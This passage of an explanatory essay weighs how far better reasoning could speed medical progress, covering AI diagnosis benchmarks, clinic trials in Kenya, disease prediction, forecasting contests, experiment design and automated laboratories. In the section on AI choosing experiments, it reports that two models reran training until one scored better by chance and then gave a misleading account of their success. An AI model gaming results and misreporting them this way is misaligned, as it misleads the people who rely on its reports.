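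This is good evidence that better reasoning can reduce the number of tests a diagnosis needs, though tests were still necessary. Raising accuracy from 79.9% to 85.5% tripled the cost, and Nori and colleagues found that the more accurate models generally spent more. The computing for each case cost only about 15 cents, so computing costs hardly limit how long a system can reason. Nearly all the expense comes from gathering information about the patient.

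The doctors' score of 20% is a poor guide to what doctors can do. Nori et al. barred them from using search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, partly because the doctors could have found the published answers online. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, so in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. They had no time limit but spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. The best of them got 41% right, which was still below GPT-4o's score.

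The game was also simpler than real diagnosis. Results arrived at once, and no test could injure the patient. If the player ordered a test that the real doctors had not, the model with access to the case file generated a plausible result. Every patient had a disease that somebody had eventually identified, so the right sequence of tests could always lead to an answer. Real patients may have nothing seriously wrong with them, or something that no existing test can detect. Because the benchmark included no healthy people, it could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose them with a disease.

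*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, down from the four times reported earlier. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it got 83% of the benchmark cases and 80% of a separate set of emergency cases right, and that Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

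### Ordinary patients

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in which 24 AI systems wrote care plans for 200 real visits to American clinics and emergency departments. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating doctors' plans. In two-thirds of the visits, the doctor ordered no tests but every AI system recommended some. Telling the systems to keep costs down narrowed the gap but did not close it.

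Unnecessary tests can do harm as well as waste money. Suppose a healthy person has 20 independent tests, each of which wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A false alarm may lead to a biopsy or a drug that the person does not need. But the Stanford comparison measured only the cost of the extra tests, not what they would have found, and a few might have caught a disease that the doctor missed.

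Several of these systems would probably do well on the journal's cases, where the patient always has something unusual and another test often helps. A superintelligence would need to recognise when the next test has almost no value. Nothing suggests this is impossible to learn. MAI-DxO saved money when its designers told it to weigh costs, and the earlier sepsis example showed how to calculate whether a test is worth waiting for.

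Language models also revise their opinions unreliably as the evidence about a patient changes, according to *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026). The *Nature Medicine* commentary warns that a model with excellent scores on multiple-choice questions may do badly when new information conflicts with the old. It cites an evaluation of 31 models on real requests for specialist advice, in which models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22% of cases.

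In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital doctor who studies diagnosis, discusses two 2026 studies of chatbots that advise the public and concludes that clinicians are still better at deciding how urgently real people need care. This does not necessarily contradict the emergency-room results from Boston, because professionals there had examined the patients and written the notes, whereas a member of the public may leave out a crucial symptom.

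### Whether fewer errors led to better health

The best evidence on how AI affects patients' health comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o, that reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but doesn't have to act on it.

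*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the AI tool. Some of the researchers work for Penda and others for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, but independent doctors judged the errors. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. When Penda telephoned the patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

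These figures also imply that the reviewing doctors found a treatment error in roughly half of all visits, even with the tool, though only about one patient in 25 did not feel better. Many errors evidently made no difference that patients noticed soon afterward. Someone with a cold, for example, will usually recover even if the clinic prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic.

A randomised controlled trial in 16 of Penda's clinics then measured health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher.

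Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). But the mix of clinics differed greatly between the groups. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect at between 13 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore did not show that the tool improved patients' health, but it did not rule out a modest benefit.

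The result was disappointing partly because there was little room for improvement. If treatment fails for about 2% of patients without AI, even perfect advice can prevent only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Such a low rate also makes benefits hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. They would need still more because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

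Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to comply were unjustified. GPT-4o was already an old model by late 2026, and a superintelligence would surely notice problems that it missed. But if officers responded to a superintelligence's warnings in the same way, much of the extra insight would be lost.

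A correct diagnosis did not always lead to treatment, either. Of the adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, fewer than a quarter in each group started treatment. Those who did would not have benefited much within 14 days, since treatment mainly prevents strokes and heart attacks years later. The tool may therefore have had benefits that the trial was too short to detect. It also seems to have saved money, because spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient and the AI cost four cents.

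The researchers do not assume that their result would be the same elsewhere. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* includes their warning that richer countries, where care is often better to begin with, need their own studies. Hospitals also differ from primary care because more of their patients are in danger of dying.

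AI has reduced deaths in a hospital trial. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol describes a randomised trial of a specialised system, not a chatbot. The system read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and alerted doctors to patients at high risk. About 3.6% of patients died within 90 days when doctors received its alerts, compared with 4.3% when they did not. Topol says an alert typically led doctors to watch the patient more closely and move them to intensive care.

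This success is consistent with the disappointing result in Kenya. The patients who triggered an alert were much more likely to die than someone with a cough in a Nairobi clinic, so there was more harm to prevent. The electrocardiogram also contained a warning sign that doctors had been unable to read, and once alerted, they could act on it immediately. However good the reasoning, whether a better judgement improves health depends heavily on how much harm there is to prevent and whether doctors learn something new that they can act on.

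### Predicting disease years ahead

Prognosis means predicting what will happen to a patient. One of the broadest attempts is Delphi-2M, an AI model that Shmatko, Jung and colleagues introduced in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). It works somewhat like a language model, but it predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come, instead of the next word in a text. It learned from the records of about 400,000 people in UK Biobank, the British health database, and covers more than 1,000 diseases.

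Researchers often test such a model on pairs of people, one who later got a disease and one who did not. The share of pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the person who got the disease is called the *area under the curve*, or AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Delphi-2M's AUC averaged about 0.76 across diseases for short-term predictions and about 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead, a loss of nearly a quarter of its advantage over guessing. On the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark, the average was about 0.67.

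Age and sex alone predict a lot, since most diseases become more common as people get older. To find out how much the rest of a person's history adds, the researchers had Delphi-2M generate possible futures for people and compared them with what happened. In the first year, about 17% of the diagnoses it generated were correct, compared with 12–13% using age and sex alone. After 20 years, the figure was below 14%, and the model's forecast was close to the average for people of the same age and sex.

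Delphi-2M had only a list of past diagnoses and a few facts such as weight, smoking and drinking, so its results can't establish that the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that even a superintelligence couldn't reduce it. A model that also used scans, genes and proteins in the blood might make accurate predictions further ahead. But some of what happens over 20 years depends on later events that no measurement taken today could fully predict, such as an infection or a decision to stop smoking.

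Even a correct prognosis doesn't show which treatment would help, because these records can be confounded in the same way as the old studies of hormone therapy.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasters of elections, wars and interest rates also work with incomplete evidence, but they often find out within weeks whether they were right. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptional forecasting records. Researchers first identified them through large forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares superforecasters with AI systems.

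In 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench's *dataset questions* are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, while its *market questions* come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people forecast or bet on events. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system has since become the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

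Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. Its results therefore reflect its ability to look things up as well as its reasoning. A medical superintelligence would probably be able to look things up too.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on later questions. The institute agrees that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and revise often. The company has a commercial reason to defend its forecasters, but these are real weaknesses in the comparison.

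Good Judgment's other serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. When researchers gave GPT-4.5 the market's prices, the correlation between its forecasts and those prices was 0.994. That model is older than the leading 2026 systems, which may behave differently. But Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. The system's explanation for one of its 2026 forecasts was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

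An AI system can score very well at forecasting by copying prediction market prices and still be of little use in medicine. Nobody runs a market on whether a particular patient's kidneys will fail, so a doctor needs a system that can make a good estimate from the evidence.

Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these interest-rate decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they gave a cut a probability of 100%, the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the AI's was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but one success is weak evidence of better judgement. If the true probability was 92%, then 92 times out of 100 a forecaster who said 100% would look better than one who said 92%, and the other eight times would look much worse.

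The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That round would replace the estimate based on 2024 with a direct comparison, but Good Judgment expects it to have the same flaws as before if the superforecasters again work alone.

### Is parity a ceiling?

Chance sets a limit on how well anyone can forecast, and AI systems might have drawn level with people because both are close to it. A common way to score forecasts helps to show what this would look like. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the available information gives an event a probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the average score is

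*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

A forecaster's average score, where lower is better, combines the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect reasoner with the same information and the forecaster's own error. For an event with a probability of 70%, the best possible average score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 50% averages 0.25, one who says 60% averages 0.22, and one who says 65% averages 0.2125. Each halving of the error improves the score by less than the one before, so forecasters near the limit will have almost equal scores even if one is noticeably better.

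On the institute's preliminary leaderboard, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. These early results suggest that superforecasters are not at the limit of forecasting accuracy, though dataset questions suit computers, which can quickly look up how often similar things have happened. The evidence on market questions is thinner, and Cassi's lead there could easily be due to chance. The institute regards the superforecasters' score as a human reference point that AI may pass. On present evidence, AI seems more likely to pass that score than to stop at it, though nobody knows how far AI forecasting can improve.

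More information can lower the limit itself. Suppose 70% of patients recover from a disease, and nothing yet recorded about them shows who will. A superintelligence can do no better than an average score of 0.21. Then someone discovers a blood test that divides the patients into two groups. Two-thirds of them have a 95% chance of recovery, and the rest have a 20% chance. The best possible score falls to

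⅔ × (0.95 × 0.05) + ⅓ × (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.085.

Even an ordinary doctor who knows the test result can now make better predictions than a superintelligence that does not.

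## How experiments rule out possibilities, and how many are needed

Someone has to discover such a blood test first, and researchers can usually think of far more experiments than they can afford to run. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to compare them. The measure, which statisticians now call *expected information gain*, is the average reduction in uncertainty over an experiment's possible results:

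expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result.

For possibilities with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

*p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + …

Take the woman of sixty who is short of breath. Suppose the doctor thinks heart failure has a probability of 40%, lung disease 30%, anaemia 20% and a blood clot 10%. The uncertainty is then about 1.85 bits. The doctor can order one of two error-free tests, one for heart failure and one for a clot. A positive result on either would settle the question. A negative result would leave 1.46 bits of uncertainty after the heart failure test and 1.53 after the clot test. The expected gains are

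heart failure test: 1.85 − (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.46) ≈ 0.97 bits

clot test: 1.85 − (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1.53) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The heart failure test is about twice as informative. The doctor might still order the clot test first, because a clot in the lungs can kill within hours. Lindley intended the measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions. For a decision, the doctor needs a different measure, the value of information.

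*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, shows that the same quantity can also be calculated as how much knowing the truth would help someone predict the result. An experiment is therefore useless if everyone already knows how it will turn out, or if its result is unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the question, as a coin toss would be in this woman's case.

### Thirty answers for a billion hypotheses

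An error-free yes-or-no experiment provides the most information, one bit, when hypotheses that predict "yes" hold half of the remaining probability and those that predict "no" hold the other half. If there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) equally likely hypotheses, one such experiment leaves about 537 million, ten leave about a million, 20 leave 1,024 and 30 leave one.

By contrast, a researcher who could test only one hypothesis at a time would need more than 500 million experiments on average. The 30 experiments could also run at the same time. Each hypothesis could be given its own 30-digit number made of ones and zeros, and each experiment could reveal one digit of the correct hypothesis's number.

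This is the best case for the view that experiments would free a superintelligence from the uncertainty tree. It assumes that experiments always give the right answer and that one exists for every way the researcher wants to split the possibilities.

### When some answers are wrong

If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, it supplies at most

1 − [*e* log₂(1/*e*) + (1 − *e*) log₂(1/(1 − *e*))] bits.

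Dividing 30 bits by this amount gives roughly the smallest number of answers that could pick out one hypothesis from a billion.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 57 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 108 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 1,030 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | about 4,150 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Near the bottom of the table, the number of answers a researcher needs is inversely proportional to the square of each answer's advantage over a coin toss. Answers that are wrong 40% of the time beat a coin toss by 10 percentage points. Answers that are wrong 45% of the time beat it by only 5, so a researcher needs four times as many.

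Better reasoning can reduce the number of answers a researcher needs when some of them are wrong. One simple method is to ask each of the 30 questions several times and accept the majority's answer. If 20% of answers are wrong, the researcher has to ask each question 19 times, or 570 times in all, to have a 95% chance of getting all 30 right. A better method is to use Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hypothesis after each answer, then choose the next question so that it splits the probability in half. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) cites a method of this kind from 1974. By that method's formula, about 131 answers are enough on average for the same reliability.

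Better reasoning thus reduces the number of answers needed by more than three-quarters. But Gretta and Price also prove that no method that nearly always succeeds can do much better than the limit in the table. People already know methods that come close to this limit, so a superintelligence with the same noisy test would gain little more. To do much better, it would have to find a less noisy test. Gretta and Price add that the cost of a question, which might be a blood test, does not clearly fall over time as the cost of computing does.

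These figures also assume that errors are independent. If a drug works against a certain tumour in a mouse but not in people, testing a hundred more mice of the same strain will probably give the same wrong answer.

### Whether an experiment exists for every split

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, explains that halving works well in ordinary searches because the possibilities come in order. Someone looking for a name in a printed directory can open it in the middle and rule out half the names. Without an order, there may be no question that divides the possibilities evenly.

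Some medical questions do have a suitable order. One example is the question of the lowest dose at which a drug works. Nearly every hypothesis predicts no effect at a tiny dose and an effect at a huge one. Each small increase in dose changes the predictions of only a few hypotheses, so at some dose in between, about half of all the hypotheses predict an effect. Nowak proved that under conditions like these, a researcher who always picks the experiment that splits the hypotheses most evenly needs a number of experiments roughly proportional to the number of bits.

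Even then, noise can limit how precise the answer is. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half the animals in a group. Near the right dose, the results become almost random, so researchers settle for a dose that is close enough.

Other questions have no such order. Suppose a researcher wants to find which of about 20,000 human genes allows a tumour cell to survive a drug. Halving the possibilities would mean switching off 10,000 genes at once. That would kill the cell with or without the drug, so the experiment couldn't show which half contains the gene.

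If the best available experiment were guaranteed to rule out only 10% of the remaining hypotheses, identifying the right one among a billion could take 198 error-free experiments. If it were guaranteed to rule out only 1%, it could take about 2,070. A superintelligence might invent experiments that split the possibilities more evenly, and its intelligence would probably help most there. Finding the best sequence of experiments is hard in the same worst-case sense as the travelling salesman problem, but Nowak's result shows that choosing the most even split each time is often nearly as good.

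The true explanation must also be on the list. Thirty halvings always leave one hypothesis, even if all billion were false.

### How many patients a trial needs

In a drug trial, each patient's outcome is extremely noisy evidence of whether the drug works. Suppose 10% of patients die on the standard treatment, and a new drug is equally likely to make no difference or to lower this to 8%. One patient's outcome on the new drug supplies about 0.0009 bits of information, some 300 times less than a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 20% of the time.

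The standard formula for the size of a trial is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the death rates in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 10% to 8%, the formula gives the number mentioned earlier:

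7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200,

or about 6,400 people in the whole trial. The difference between the death rates is squared, so smaller benefits quickly become expensive to detect. A fall from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 people per group.

No analysis of the results can avoid this noise, but researchers can choose a more informative trial. They could recruit sicker patients, of whom 30% would die without the drug. If the drug prevents a fifth of deaths however ill the patients are, it would reduce that to 24%, a difference that takes only about 850 people per group to detect. A superintelligence that was better at prognosis could identify such patients more accurately. Doctors would then have to judge whether the result also applies to people who are less ill.

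### Why tailored treatment needs much larger trials

Doctors want to know which patients a drug helps most. Statisticians call the difference between a treatment's effects in two types of patient an *interaction*. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why interactions are hard to measure.

Suppose a drug improves a score by 20 points on average, but by 15 in women and 25 in men. The difference between the sexes, called the interaction, is 10 points, half the average effect. If half the patients are women, each sex's effect is estimated from only half the data, and the researcher has to subtract one estimate from the other. This makes the estimate of the interaction twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average effect. An effect half as large with twice the uncertainty is four times harder to distinguish from zero.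 Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of people, detecting the interaction as reliably as the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

For the drug that lowers deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial would need about 100,000 people instead of 6,400 to detect an interaction of this relative size. Gelman calculates that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it does detect the interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

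Researchers who look at enough types of patient will also find interactions that don't exist. ISIS-2, a heart attack trial published in 1988, found that aspirin clearly saved lives. As a warning, the researchers divided the patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra.

The factor of 16 depends on how large the interaction is relative to the average effect. Gelman worked through other cases in a 2023 piece with the same title. If the drug improves the score by 10 points in half the patients and 30 in the other half, detecting the interaction takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect. If the improvements are 0 and 40 points, both take the same number of people.

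This makes tailoring more feasible than the factor of 16 suggests. If a drug gives women 15 points and men 25, both should normally take it, so failing to detect the difference may do no harm. But if it helps half of patients and harms the other half, the difference in effect between the halves is more than twice the average effect and is easier to detect than the average effect.

Small groups are a greater problem. Suppose a drug does nothing for one type of patient, who makes up a tenth of the trial, and works equally well in everyone else. By the same reasoning, detecting that difference takes nine times as many people as detecting the average effect. If the type makes up 1% of the trial, it takes 99 times as many, or about 635,000 people for the drug in the example. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide patients into 1,024 types, and a separate trial of 6,400 people for each type would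 require more than six million people.

A superintelligence would therefore need some idea of what to test. Gelman notes that the factor of 16 does not generally apply to methods that use knowledge from outside the trial. Someone who understands why a drug works might predict that it will help only patients whose tumours carry a certain mutation, and then run a trial to check that one prediction. But that understanding usually comes from earlier experiments.

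### Six ways to need fewer experiments

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse only shortens the trip to 72 minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour. But they list six ways thinking can replace or speed up experiments, and they expect the need for data to slow an AI much less than people assume.

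*Finding the answer in existing data* sometimes works, as the reanalysis of hormone therapy showed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems can learn to control robots, sometimes by training only in simulation. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, a forum post, argues more generally that experience is useful only because it reveals how a system works. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see, without playing a game, that the centre square is a good opening move.

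One reader answered with the example of a worn pinball table. A superintelligence could learn the table's irregularities without playing thousands of games, by filming the ball as it crossed the surface in several directions and hit the bumpers at different angles. But it could not learn them from just a photograph and the laws of physics. The post's author replied that measuring the table this way is an alternative to practice. That is true, but somebody still has to take the measurements, and patients have many more irregularities than a pinball table.

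*Finding a faster test that is just as reliable* has greatly helped research on HIV. Early trials counted AIDS cases and deaths. Researchers later learned, from earlier studies that had recorded both the virus and these outcomes, that the amount of virus in the blood predicted the outcomes well, so they could judge a new drug within months. Lp(a) also seemed a promising quick measurement, but the pelacarsen trial made it look less promising.

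*Running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel* can give a reliable answer if their errors are independent. If each of 19 tests is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.16% of the time, but if a shared flaw makes all 19 wrong at the same time, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. A superintelligence could combine tests with different weaknesses, such as experiments on human cells, experiments on animals and analyses of genetic data, though it would need results from patients to learn how often these tests are wrong together.

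Researchers already commonly *run several tests at once and separate the results*. In a *factorial* trial, they test two or more treatments on the same group of patients, assigning each treatment independently of the others. ISIS-2 gave 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. Within five weeks, 13.2% of those who received neither had died of heart attacks, strokes or related causes, compared with 8.0% of those who received both. Every patient provided evidence about both drugs, so the trial tested two drugs for little more than the cost of testing one.

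The saving mostly disappears if the researchers also want to know whether the drugs change each other's effects. According to a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, detecting an interaction twice the size of the main effect takes 664 people in total, while detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes 10,624, again 16 times as many. The number of treatments a patient can safely take is also limited, and the average patient in a factorial trial of 30 drugs would receive 15.

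Pooled testing is another example. In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman suggested mixing blood samples from several army recruits and testing the mixture for syphilis. If 1% of 1,000 people are infected, a laboratory can test 100 mixtures of ten samples each, then retest everyone in the nine or ten mixtures that come back positive. This takes about 196 tests instead of 1,000. The method works because blood samples can be tested together, but it would not be safe to test ten new drugs together in one patient.

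*Building tools that run experiments faster* is the most ambitious idea on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug a researcher wants to test, and another that takes instructions by radio. Biologists already do something a little like this with the problem of the 20,000 genes. They switch off one gene in each of millions of cells, grow the cells together with a drug, and read the DNA of the survivors. Robot laboratories could extend this approach, though drugs for slow diseases would still take time to show effects in people.

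Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because people kept improving its methods. This is a fair example of removing a bottleneck, but the project was reading a fixed DNA sequence, which faster machines could speed up, whereas they can't make a patient's arteries respond any sooner.

Preparing for every likely answer instead of running a test is like prescribing a broad-spectrum antibiotic. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that did not. An unused clock does no harm, but a doctor who gave a patient drugs for ten possible diseases would have to worry about ten sets of side effects and 45 possible interactions between pairs of drugs.

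Researchers can also change a trial as results come in, which is called an *adaptive* design. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that engineers fit space probes with general-purpose instruments so that they can try new ideas without launching another probe. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments had similar flexibility. From March 2020, it randomly assigned hospital patients to several treatments, dropped those that did not work and added new ones. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. The trial could adapt quickly because hospitals were full of patients and the outcome took only four weeks to measure. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would produce few results to act on for years.

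### How well AI chooses experiments

Most of these methods depend on choosing experiments well. In October 2026, two studies tested this skill in AI research and reached different conclusions.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight problems, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best of them.

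Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Roughly, this means it could match their results with less than half the experimental computing time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months.

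Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments by making an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while it waited for results. The model began writing down numerical predictions in advance and deciding what would make it abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38%, though the plausible range runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

The models did worse at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness would matter far more in medicine, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, precise scoring. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though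 with so few problems this could be due to chance.

The other study, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), required a new idea. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

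Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and then gave a misleading account of their success. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A medical researcher who did the same with drug trials could make a useless drug look effective.

The results are compatible, because improving a score by combining known methods is easier than inventing a new one. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found that none contained a truly new component. Neither did the human experts' submissions, so the problems may not have required one. Choosing which ideas deserve an experiment is another skill. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with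 an estimated 77% for other people and 50% for guessing.

Epoch AI tested only one invention, and models are improving quickly, so its result is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Both October studies also concern AI research, where experiments are unusually quick and easy to repeat. A researcher can often finish an experiment within hours and run it again, changing only the random numbers it started from. A drug trial may take thousands of people and several years, and nobody can repeat it on the same patients as they were before the first dose.

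## Whether cheap laboratory experiments would remove the bottleneck

Experiments on cells and molecules are much easier to repeat than drug trials. A laboratory can grow more of the same cells, give them a different drug and often have a result within days. The strongest case for superintelligence in medicine therefore depends more on running a huge number of these experiments than on exceptional deduction.

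### Billions of robots

In a forum discussion of what a superintelligence could do with existing data, one participant asked why it would be limited to existing data. The participant expected people to use some of their powerful new tools to make robots and computer chips, and the number of robots to grow exponentially. With billions of specialised robots, someone could give the superintelligence a goal, such as making rats live longer, and have it rank every possible experiment by how much knowledge it should yield for its cost. The robots would run the best experiments, the superintelligence would update its beliefs, and the cycle would repeat.

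This plan directly answers the Sherlock Holmes problem. A superintelligence would not need to deduce which of a thousand explanations is true if it could test all of them within days. It would not have to choose its experiments perfectly, either. If it wasted half of a billion experiments, it would still have 500 million useful ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) makes a more modest version of the argument. It says that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", and that automated laboratories can remove this bottleneck.

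The plan will produce treatments only if four things are true:

1. Machines can do the experiments with little human help.
2. Each experiment becomes cheap.
3. Running many experiments at once makes up for the slowness of some of them.
4. What happens in the laboratory predicts what will happen in patients.

### What automated laboratories have done

The experiment behind OpenAI's announcement was a joint project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA and other ingredients. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed them in tiny wells, and instruments measured how much of a glowing test protein each recipe produced. GPT-5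 used the results to design the next round.

In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another team had recently reported. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the main rounds had serious design errors.

People still prepared and loaded the ingredients, wrote the programs that controlled the robots, and changed some of the solutions when early results varied too much. The largest improvement came in the fourth of six rounds, but by then people had supplied better DNA and a better bacterial extract. They had also just given GPT-5 internet access and the rival team's paper, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning.

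The experiments could probably be done much faster. Each reaction normally took about 20 hours, yet the six rounds took six months. A laboratory that completed a round every day would fit about 180 into the same time. Cost may be harder to reduce, because Smith and colleagues note that automated laboratories spend most of their money on ingredients and disposable equipment, not on staff. Running a billion robots would multiply that expense, though a superintelligence might find cheaper supplies, as GPT-5 did here.

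AI has also made it faster to decide what to test. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed small proteins to attach to 15 target proteins. Many drugs begin to act by attaching to a protein in this way. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that people had written the working knowledge for such a project into the instructions but had not specified where on the target a protein should attach. The models worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time on a task that normally takes specialists weeks or months.

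Outside laboratories then made and tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 of them (27%) stuck to their targets. Anthropic considers 10–15% typical. Fourteen of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. On one target from a public competition, Claude's success rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the human entrants. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target worked. That target was a bacterial protein with a smooth surface and little to hold on to.

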